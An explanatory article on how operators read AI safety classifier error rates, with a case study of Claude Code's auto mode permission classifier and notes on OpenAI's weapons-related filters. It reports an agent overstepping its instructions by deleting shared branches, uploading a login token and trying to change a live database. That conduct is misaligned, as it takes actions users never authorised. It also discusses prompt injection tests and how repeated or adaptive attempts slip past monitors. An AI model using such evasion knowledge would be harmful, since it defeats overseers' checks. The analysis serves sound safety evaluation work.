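# How operators interpret and communicate the known error rates of AI safety classifiers

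## What a classifier's error rates do and do not tell

A safety classifier is a program that sorts content into harmful and harmless. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, payment firms use them to catch fraud, and social media platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. Companies that offer AI systems run them on users' requests and the systems' answers. The operator is whoever deploys a classifier and decides what happens when it flags or passes an item. The vendor that built it may be a different company. Meta, for example, releases its Llama Guard classifiers for other companies to run on their own services.

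No classifier catches everything. Vendors and operators estimate how much one lets through by running it on a test set, which is a set of examples people have already labelled as harmful or harmless, and expressing its mistakes as one or two percentages. To use those percentages to estimate harm on a live service, operators also need to know several other things, starting with how rare harmful items are.

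### A million messages

Suppose a service screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering, is 0.1%. If the classifier's miss rate (or false-negative rate), the share of harmful items it lets through, is 5%, then 50 of the 1,000 harmful messages reach their recipients. If its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, is 0.5%, then it flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless messages.

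| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The remaining rates follow from the table. Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, is one minus the miss rate, or 95%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 950 out of 5,945, or about 16%. The residual rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful and gets through, is 50 in 1,000,000, or 0.005%.

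These figures describe the same classifier on the same batch of messages, but they leave very different impressions. The operator could truthfully announce that harm gets through in only 0.005% of messages, and a critic could reply, just as truthfully, that about five in six flags are wrong. Precision and the residual rate also change with the number of harmful messages, even if the classifier stays the same. If that number rises tenfold, to 10,000, and both error rates stay the same, precision rises to about 66% and the residual rate to 0.05%. Since the residual rate is the base rate multiplied by the miss rate, it may fall because the classifier improved or only because fewer people sent harmful messages.

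Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier sorts correctly, is even less informative. In the example it is 99.5%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9%. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows how much accuracy can leave out about real models. The benchmark draws about 200 items from each of seven existing safety collections, half of them harmful and half harmless, and asks every model whether to flag each one. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size, wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. A service that screened messages with Llama-3.1-8B would block most of its ordinary traffic, while one that used OLMo-2-7B would let through more than half of the harmful messages.

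The operator has to judge which error matters more. Hu expresses this judgement as an expected cost, R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss, where π is the base rate, FA is the false-positive rate, and λ is the number of wrong flags that one miss is worth. In the million-message example, the two terms are equal when λ is about 100, so wrong flags should concern an operator more if it considers a miss less serious than 100 of them. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B is the preferred model under this formula when harmful content makes up 5% of the total or less, despite its many misses. Counting each miss as ten wrong flags shifts the preference towards models that miss less.

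### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag anything that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Raising the threshold removes wrong flags and adds misses, and lowering it does the opposite. A miss rate therefore applies to one threshold and will usually be different at another.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measured how much detection a classifier can lose when its false-positive rate is lowered. The researchers trained a language model, Llama-3-8B, to judge whether text is safe, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model caught 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. The researchers then tightened the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, 3% and 1% in turn. The table below applies their average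 results to the million messages.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful messages caught (of 1,000) | Harmless messages flagged (of 999,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 76.9% | 769 | 152,847 |
| 5% | 46.0% | 460 | 49,950 |
| 3% | 32.2% | 322 | 29,970 |
| 1% | 13.8% | 138 | 9,990 |

The bottom row matters most in practice, because few services can accept flagging 15% of harmless traffic. Chegini and colleagues write that deployments require false-positive rates "often below 1%". In that range, reasoning before the verdict lowered recall. When the model gave its verdict directly, its recall was still 40.0% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

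Later studies of guards, the classifiers that screen an AI system's inputs or outputs, had similar results. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a reasoning guard with a smaller classifier that outputs only a label. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reasoning guard's recall was 10.1% and the smaller classifier's was 44.8%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a reasoning guard that reads images as well as text, and found that it kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false-positive rate was limited to 1%. About 99.8% of that guard's scores were at zero or one, which left the operator almost no range in which to set a threshold. Na built the label-only classifier in both papers and tested only one reasoning guard in the image paper, so these results would be weak evidence on their own. However, Chegini and colleagues found the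 same pattern on most of their datasets and across several families of models.

Reasoning may push a model's scores towards the extremes, even when the model is wrong. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. No threshold can separate such an error from a correct flag. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, and a good score at the default setting is weak evidence about performance at the setting an operator actually uses.

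Human review can ease the trade-off if the classifier's confidence scores identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B was least confident, as if for human review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

### How much a test can establish

Even at a fixed threshold, the measured rate is an estimate from a sample. A classifier that misses 50 of 1,000 harmful test examples has a measured miss rate of 5%, but another 1,000 examples of the same kind might have produced 43 or 58 misses. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For 50 misses in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. For 5 misses in 100, also 5%, it runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%.

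If testers drew many fresh test sets and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true miss rate. The "95%" describes this method. It does not mean that the live service's miss rate will stay inside the interval on 95% of days.

A test with no misses should be read with the same caution. If the true miss rate is p and the examples are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n harmful examples is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with zero complications, for any series of more than 30 patients.

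The rule also works in reverse, to find how large a test must be. To claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough harmful examples that a classifier with a 5% miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. That chance is 5.1% with 58 examples and 4.8% with 59, so the claim requires 59 examples with no misses. If the classifier misses any, the test must be larger. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of automated control policies, gives figures for the same 5% limit at 90% confidence, where 45 trials are enough if none fails, but 77 are needed if one fails and 105 if two fail.

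Only harmful examples count towards these totals. At a base rate of 0.1%, a tester sampling ordinary traffic would have to label about 59,000 messages to find 59 harmful ones. This is one reason to collect harmful examples separately, but doing so makes the test set differ from the traffic.

Very low rates are harder to establish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the arithmetic to tests where evaluators try to get harmful output from an AI model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a suite of 313 prompts would produce no harmful output 73% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite the paper reviews has 2,100.

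The formula assumes that trials are independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published, and found counts that do not fit this assumption. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Thirty attempts at one task give less information about other tasks than thirty separate tasks would. A published 0% with no denominator and no rounding rule may not mean that zero events occurred.

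### Ceiling or reference point

People can read a published error rate as a guaranteed ceiling, the most that the system will ever miss, or as a reference point, the expected level against which they judge whether later failures are normal. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has a published miss rate of 17%. An observed rate of 20% would exceed a guaranteed ceiling, but against a reference point it would only raise the question of whether chance could explain the extra three points. The percentage alone does not show which reading is right, and each reading depends on conditions that the operator has to ensure separately.

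### What a guaranteed ceiling requires

The average miss rate measured in a test is not a maximum. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, a service that receives 1,000 harmful messages a day will miss more than 50 of them on nearly half of days, by chance alone. An operator that wants to promise a maximum has to state an upper bound, such as the 6.5% at the top of the interval above. Even that bound applies to the long-run rate, and the miss rate on some days will exceed it.

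*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bases a deployment rule on an upper bound on the probability of a previously unseen failure. Testers keep drawing inputs and recording failures, and they release the system only once the bound drops below a chosen limit. The bound remains valid however often they check it, unlike an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which will be wrong more than 5% of the time if a tester recalculates it after every example and stops when the result is favourable. In the paper's simplest case, the guarantee holds for inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

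Live traffic seldom has such a distribution, so a ceiling on the miss rate can be far too low. In Hu's benchmark, the model Qwen2.5-7B missed none of the 100 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a collection of dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. By the rule of three, that result would support a ceiling of about 3%. The same model missed 32% of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which sorts harms into 14 categories, and 47% of those from Ethics, a collection of short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. The 3% ceiling is correctly calculated, but it applies only to prompts like those in XSTest.

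Dedicated guards have a similar weakness. Hu ran four of them on the same items, leaving out Ethics because content guards are not meant to judge everyday morality.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average of six) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

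Google's guard ShieldGemma had the fewest wrong flags and the most misses. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harms in BeaverTails. That is a poor result for an operator who wants broad protection, but the guard may still do well on the four types Google designed it for. Hu's guard figures are averages over six collections, so they do not show how far each guard's performance drops on data unlike its training data. WildGuard and Aegis scored better, but their training data overlapped with the collections that share their names, which may have inflated their scores.

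An operator's own configuration can also make a classifier's error rate differ from the published one. Hu asked the general-purpose models to answer (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag", and then swapped the letters. On the Ethics items, the swap raised Gemma-2-9B's miss rate from 6% to 46%. An operator that relies on a model's published error rate but writes its own instructions may be using a configuration that nobody has tested.

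Finally, a ceiling holds only while nobody adapts to the filter. A 5% miss rate means that one harmful message in twenty gets through when senders make no special effort to evade the classifier. Someone who sends twenty versions of the same request has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt is independent. A sender who can see which versions succeed will do better, because later attempts build on earlier ones and no longer resemble the test set. Hu acknowledges that publishing the benchmark's measurements could help an adversary find a moderator that under-flags a particular kind of harm.

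### What a reference point requires

An operator that treats the rate as a reference point relies less on the test and more on its own monitoring. Above all, it needs a way to count misses after deployment, which means finding harmful items among those the classifier did not flag. In the million-message example, the 994,055 messages that passed include 50 harmful ones, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the passed messages at random would have about a 60% chance of finding no harmful ones. The reviewer would have to read close to 60,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

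Reviewing only the messages that scored just below the threshold takes less work, but it works only if the misses are there. If a guard gives nearly every item a score of zero or one, the misses would be among the harmless messages at zero, and the review would find very few of them. A miss rate is a share of all harmful items, so someone also has to review the 5,945 flagged messages to establish that 950 of them were flagged correctly.

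Complaints and incident reports cost less than either kind of review, but they are hard to turn into a rate. Medicine has long dealt with this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who assess the harms of treatments, recommends asking two questions about any claim that no adverse events occurred: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers follow, and for how long? An operator that reports few misses since launch should expect the same questions. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drugs advises against estimating the frequency of a side effect from spontaneous reports at all. It recommends using the rule of three to calculate an upper limit from the number of patients in trials, even though this can make a rare effect look more common than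 it is. User reports about a filtered service have a similar flaw, because nobody knows what share of recipients complain.

Once the operator has a count of misses, it needs to decide how many will prompt it to act. Suppose it can identify 100 harmful messages a month, including both those the classifier caught and those it missed, and expects 5 misses. If it acts at 10 or more misses, chance alone will trigger a response in about 3% of months. But if the true miss rate doubles to 10%, the operator will notice in only about 55% of months. With 1,000 identified messages and an action level of 65 misses, false alarms would be slightly rarer and the operator would almost always notice a doubling. A lower action level would bring earlier warnings but more false alarms, the same tradeoff the operator faces when it sets the classifier's threshold.

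The operator also has to decide beforehand what it will do if misses reach the level that triggers action, such as lowering the classifier's threshold or suspending the service until engineers find the cause. If it hasn't set both the level and the response, it can call almost any number of misses normal, because the published rate already implies that some will occur.

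## Claude Code's auto mode and its published miss rate of 17 percent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a task, and the AI model Claude carries it out by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each edit or command. Users who tired of these requests could turn them off with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" setting. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, and published the classifier's error rates, including a miss rate of 17%.

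Anthropic is the classifier's vendor and mostly its operator too, because it decides what happens after the classifier blocks an action. Users and their employers share the operator's role because they choose whether to run auto mode and can add their own rules.

### What the classifier decides

Claude sometimes does more than the user asked. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's internal incident log. Claude deleted code branches from a server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. In each case it was trying to complete the task. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, and it tuned the classifier mainly to catch them and honest mistakes.

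The classifier is itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It receives the user's messages and the commands Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It has to judge both whether an action could do damage and whether the user authorised it. If a user asks Claude to clean up old branches and Claude starts deleting branches on a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Most actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code automatically approves file reads and edits inside the project folder.

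The classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags one, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. The second stage can therefore reverse a wrong block, but it cannot catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It used the first, 10,000 real Claude Code calls by its own employees, to measure how often the classifier wrongly blocked an action. The second set contained 52 real overeager actions, and the third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the user's systems.

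| | False-positive rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage wrongly blocks 850, and the second stage clears about 810 of those. But it also lets through about 10 more of every 100 overeager actions, so more than half of the final misses are actions the first stage had stopped.

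Under Hu's cost formula, if one screened call in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone is better only for a user who considers one miss at least as bad as about 780 wrong blocks. Someone working on a live customer database might well think so. Anthropic did not publish the share of calls that are dangerous, so users cannot do this calculation with real figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Claude Code Codex and Agentic Coding 7 Auto Mode* that the gap between the stages meant Anthropic could have chosen a different balance of errors.

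### What 52 actions can establish

The 17% figure presumably reflects nine misses out of 52 (17.3%). The 95% confidence interval is then about 9% to 30%, so the classifier could plausibly miss as few as one overeager action in eleven or as many as three in ten.

The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Averaging several runs over the same actions could produce 6.6%, but Anthropic does not explain the figure. If the 17% is also an average, the count of nine is only approximate, but the interval would hardly be narrower because repeated runs add no new actions to the test.

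The increase from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six actions. The synthetic test supports the same conclusion on a larger sample, with misses rising from 18 to 57 in 1,000. The 5.7% miss rate has a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but the test covers only one kind of harm.

The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions also makes the miss rate uncertain. Each action was one that an employee refused or that was flagged afterwards, so the test set contains no dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those. The employees' work may also differ from that of other users.

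The 17% also belongs to an older version of the classifier. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier model, and users of recent versions can choose another. They can also specify which systems the classifier should treat as trusted. A newer model may well have a lower miss rate, but Anthropic's later announcements report no new result for the 52 actions.

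### Wrong blocks in a long session

A long task can involve hundreds of screened calls, so even a false-positive rate of 0.4% can make at least one wrong block more likely than not. If each call has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 calls is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. The first stage alone would wrongly block an average of 17 of those 200 calls.

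Anthropic responded by limiting the disruption each wrong block causes. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code passes the refusal back to Claude with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. A wrong block therefore usually leads to a single retry. Anthropic notes that even a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks would be a serious problem for long tasks if each one ended the session.

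Claude Code asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, it would take about 5,000 screened calls to produce 20 wrong blocks. Wrong blocks tend to cluster, because Claude often retries something similar while the classifier still lacks the same information. If they were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million for any given three calls. Anthropic says the usual cause of repeated blocks is missing context about the user's systems.

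The same limits give dangerous actions fewer chances to get through. If Claude proposed three dangerous actions, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. With ten, that rises to about 84%. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached a limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but Claude keeps working, so the limits no longer cap the number of attempts in unattended runs. Recent versions partly compensate by starting these runs in manual mode unless the user chooses otherwise.

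### "The honest number"

Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number", apparently because the actions in that test came from real work. It could have given more prominence to the 5.7% from its larger test, or pooled the two tests and reported about 6%. The phrase is fair with regard to realism, but Anthropic printed no confidence interval beside the figure, so readers have to notice the sample size of 52 and work out the uncertainty themselves.

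Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It called auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who skips permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It intended auto mode for people who skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval takes more effort than the added safety is worth. It advised against replacing careful review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

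This wording leaves users to compare the classifier's miss rate with their own. It does not present the rate as a guaranteed maximum, and the rate is not quite a reference point either, because Anthropic did not say how many misses would be abnormal. On the March figure, a person who catches more than 83% of dangerous actions does better than the classifier. If the true miss rate is 30%, the top of the interval, catching more than 70% would be enough. Someone who skips permissions catches none, so for that person auto mode is an improvement at any miss rate below 100%.

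The comparison helps a user choose between two options, but it does not show that either is safe enough. It also assumes that the user would otherwise choose the alternative. A company that could run Claude in an isolated environment, with no access to anything valuable, has a third option that neither of Anthropic's two comparisons covers. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said that auto mode reduces risk but "doesn't eliminate it entirely", and recommended that users continue to run it in isolated environments.

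The documentation now states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". It uses the phrase "hard guarantee" for deny rules, which users can write to block particular commands. A deny rule matches the text of a command without estimating what the user intended, and its guarantee covers only commands that match.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported on 14 August that the change had taken effect that day. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider, except for organisations that handle health data under a special configuration. On 22 October, Anthropic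 added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

Making auto mode the default changed who relies on the classifier. In March, users had to turn auto mode on, and Anthropic could direct it at people who would otherwise have skipped permissions. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) pointed out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Some of those people reviewed each action carefully, and Anthropic had said that auto mode was arguably a regression for them.

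Anthropic defended the default by arguing that few users review permission requests carefully. It set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The August post does not repeat the 17% miss rate. As part of its evidence, Anthropic cited that users approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% reported in March. This is weak evidence on its own, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also pointed out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may do so because they want different work done, not because the plans are dangerous.

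Data on how users configure Claude Code support the argument better. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In many sessions, then, the practical alternative to auto mode was little or no review.

### The study with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on code in an environment prepared for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

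The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught a command, so readers can work out the rest of the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

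Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, testers refused six. Adding them as a second check would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about one in six early on to about one in twenty after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

With more than a thousand sessions, chance cannot explain a gap this wide. The more serious doubts are about how well the study represents ordinary use. The testers worked on unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it than a developer whose own database could be damaged. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Planting a single dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones is fairly realistic, since dangerous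 actions are rare in normal work too.

The kind of command the study used may have favoured the classifier. In March, Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked Claude to clean up a pull request without meaning to let it overwrite the shared history. A dangerous command inserted into an unrelated session probably comes with little that looks like consent, so the study may have avoided the classifier's main weakness.

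Anthropic also commissioned the study of its own product and published only a summary, which doesn't include the commands or the number of different commands. If the research company repeated a small number of commands many times, the classifier's 1,053 results would provide less information than the same number of results from different commands.

These doubts probably do not change which of the two did better. Even if developers working on their own code were four times as attentive as the testers, they would catch about 54% of dangerous commands, well below the 70% the classifier would catch at the unfavourable end of the March interval. The study is good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving requests out of habit, but it provides no evidence about people who review carefully, because it did not test them separately.

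The testers in the study missed 86% of the commands, so even a classifier that missed 80% would have done better. An operator that justifies a miss rate only by comparing it with that of inattentive people could therefore justify almost any rate.

Anthropic supplemented the study with data from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the testers' sessions, these involved real work, but the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged minor problems more often in auto mode, its share of serious harm would look lower even if nothing else differed. Users also chose their own mode, and those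 who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Neither comparison accounts for the possibility that Claude may do more work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The number of misses depends on how many dangerous actions Claude attempts as well as on the miss rate. On the study's figures, attempts would have to rise almost eightfold before auto mode let through as many dangerous actions as the testers did. A much smaller rise would matter for a user who already reviewed carefully.

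### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI safety company inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and recommended improvements, which Anthropic made. Apollo Research published no miss rates, but Anthropic reported that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes.

The 7% miss rate covers both attacks that Apollo Research had shown to Anthropic and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The separate set is the better test because Anthropic could not adjust the classifier to fit it. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original also missed 12% of the separate set, the improved version missed nearly 8%. Anthropic did not report the miss rate for the separate set or the number of attacks,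 so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval.

Anthropic warned readers not to take the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported the substance of this caveat along with the figure. The March results suggest that tests using malicious attacks understate the miss rate in ordinary use, since the classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out but 17% of real overeager actions. An openly malicious action may be easier to recognise than a well-meant one that goes slightly beyond the user's instructions.

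Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. It prepared 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the automatic review mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

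If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. The effective number of trials is approximately

n_eff = 720 / (1 + 9ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario. If ρ is 0, all 720 attempts count. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 131, and the bound rises to 2.3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 72, and the bound is about 4%. With no successes, the data give no way to estimate ρ.

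Counting scenarios instead of attempts avoids the problem. Attacks succeeded in none of the 72 scenarios, so with 95% confidence, they would succeed at least once in ten attempts in fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios. For claims about new attacks, 4% is a more defensible upper bound than 0.4%, but it still holds only if future attacks resemble those tested. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a real attacker could optimise against the current one.

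Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weak evidence about the classifier itself. When Trajectory Labs bypassed the permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts without the classifier would produce no successes about half the time. Most of the resistance came from the models, and the test was too small to show how much auto mode added.

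Independent results have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an 81% miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a security researcher's claim of an attack that usually succeeds.

| Test set | Size | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 actions | 17% |
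| Synthetic attempts to send data out, March | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues | 253 actions, harmless ones included | 81% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before changes | Not published | 12% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after changes | Not published | 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Trajectory Labs' prompt injections | 720 attempts on 72 scenarios, per model | 0% |

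These rates do not form a trend, because Anthropic changed the classifier between March and August and the tests involved different kinds of danger. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different workload and do not claim that the figures contradict each other. The last row measures something different, because an injection has to get past both Claude and the classifier to succeed. An operator would have to use the rate from the test that most closely resembles its own work. For ordinary coding, that is still the test with 52 actions.

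### How users and commentators read the 17%

Commentators repeated the 17% figure correctly, but some left out part of its context. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, converted it into "roughly one in six genuinely dangerous actions" and credited Anthropic with transparency. The arithmetic is right, but the phrase applies a result from 52 overeager actions to dangerous actions in general. Ji and colleagues described the 17% as a rate on production traffic, although only the 0.4% false-positive rate came from a sample of ordinary calls. Mowshowitz mentioned the small sample and, as Anthropic had intended, considered the rate acceptable for people who would otherwise take greater risks. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* covered the launch and gave the limits of three and 20 blocks, but not the miss rate.

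On the day of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are not deterministic. He preferred a sandbox, which uses fixed rules to limit the files and networks an agent can reach, whatever the classifier decides. A lower miss rate would not answer this objection. After the August announcement, Willison accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result.

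The companies in Vorwerck's interviews rely on auto mode for most of their work but add controls where a mistake would be serious. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action himself. At the healthcare company Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical. None of them mentions a miss rate in the article. They appear to decide how far to trust the classifier by considering how bad a mistake would be, as the Gusto engineer says directly, rather than how often one will occur.

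Gusto counted denials and found at least one in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work without obstructing legitimate tasks. The figure can't show that by itself, because a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same share in sessions of 26 screened calls, even if every denial were wrong. A count of denials also doesn't measure misses.

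Anthropic is in a better position to count misses, but auto mode makes one of its sources less useful. Some of the 52 actions entered the March test set because an employee refused them at a permission prompt. Auto mode is now the default inside Anthropic, so employees see fewer prompts, and more of the new examples will have to come from problems noticed after an action has run. The August post describes three dangerous actions that the classifier stopped inside the company, but no internal misses. According to the documentation, Anthropic can turn auto mode off remotely, so it could respond quickly if misses rose. It did not say in either the March or August post how many misses would lead it to do so.

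## Filters against weapons-related requests at OpenAI and Anthropic

When Claude Code's auto mode misses a dangerous action, the damage usually falls on one user or company. A single miss could do far more harm when OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters screen requests for help with weapons that could kill many people. OpenAI has published the share of test cases its filters catch. Anthropic has published how much ordinary traffic its filter refuses and how often hired testers find a serious way past it. None of these figures measures how often the filters miss dangerous requests in live traffic.

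### OpenAI's two filters

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a version of the company's chatbot that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards it requires for models that can, as a precaution.

The company trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Two filters then check the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answer. A topical classifier identifies content about biology, and a reasoning monitor, which is a language model, assesses whether that content is too dangerous to show. As in auto mode's two-stage design, the second filter can clear harmless content that the first one flags,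 but it doesn't check content that the first one lets through.

| | What it has to find | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Conversations about biology | Content representative of live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content within biology | Deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

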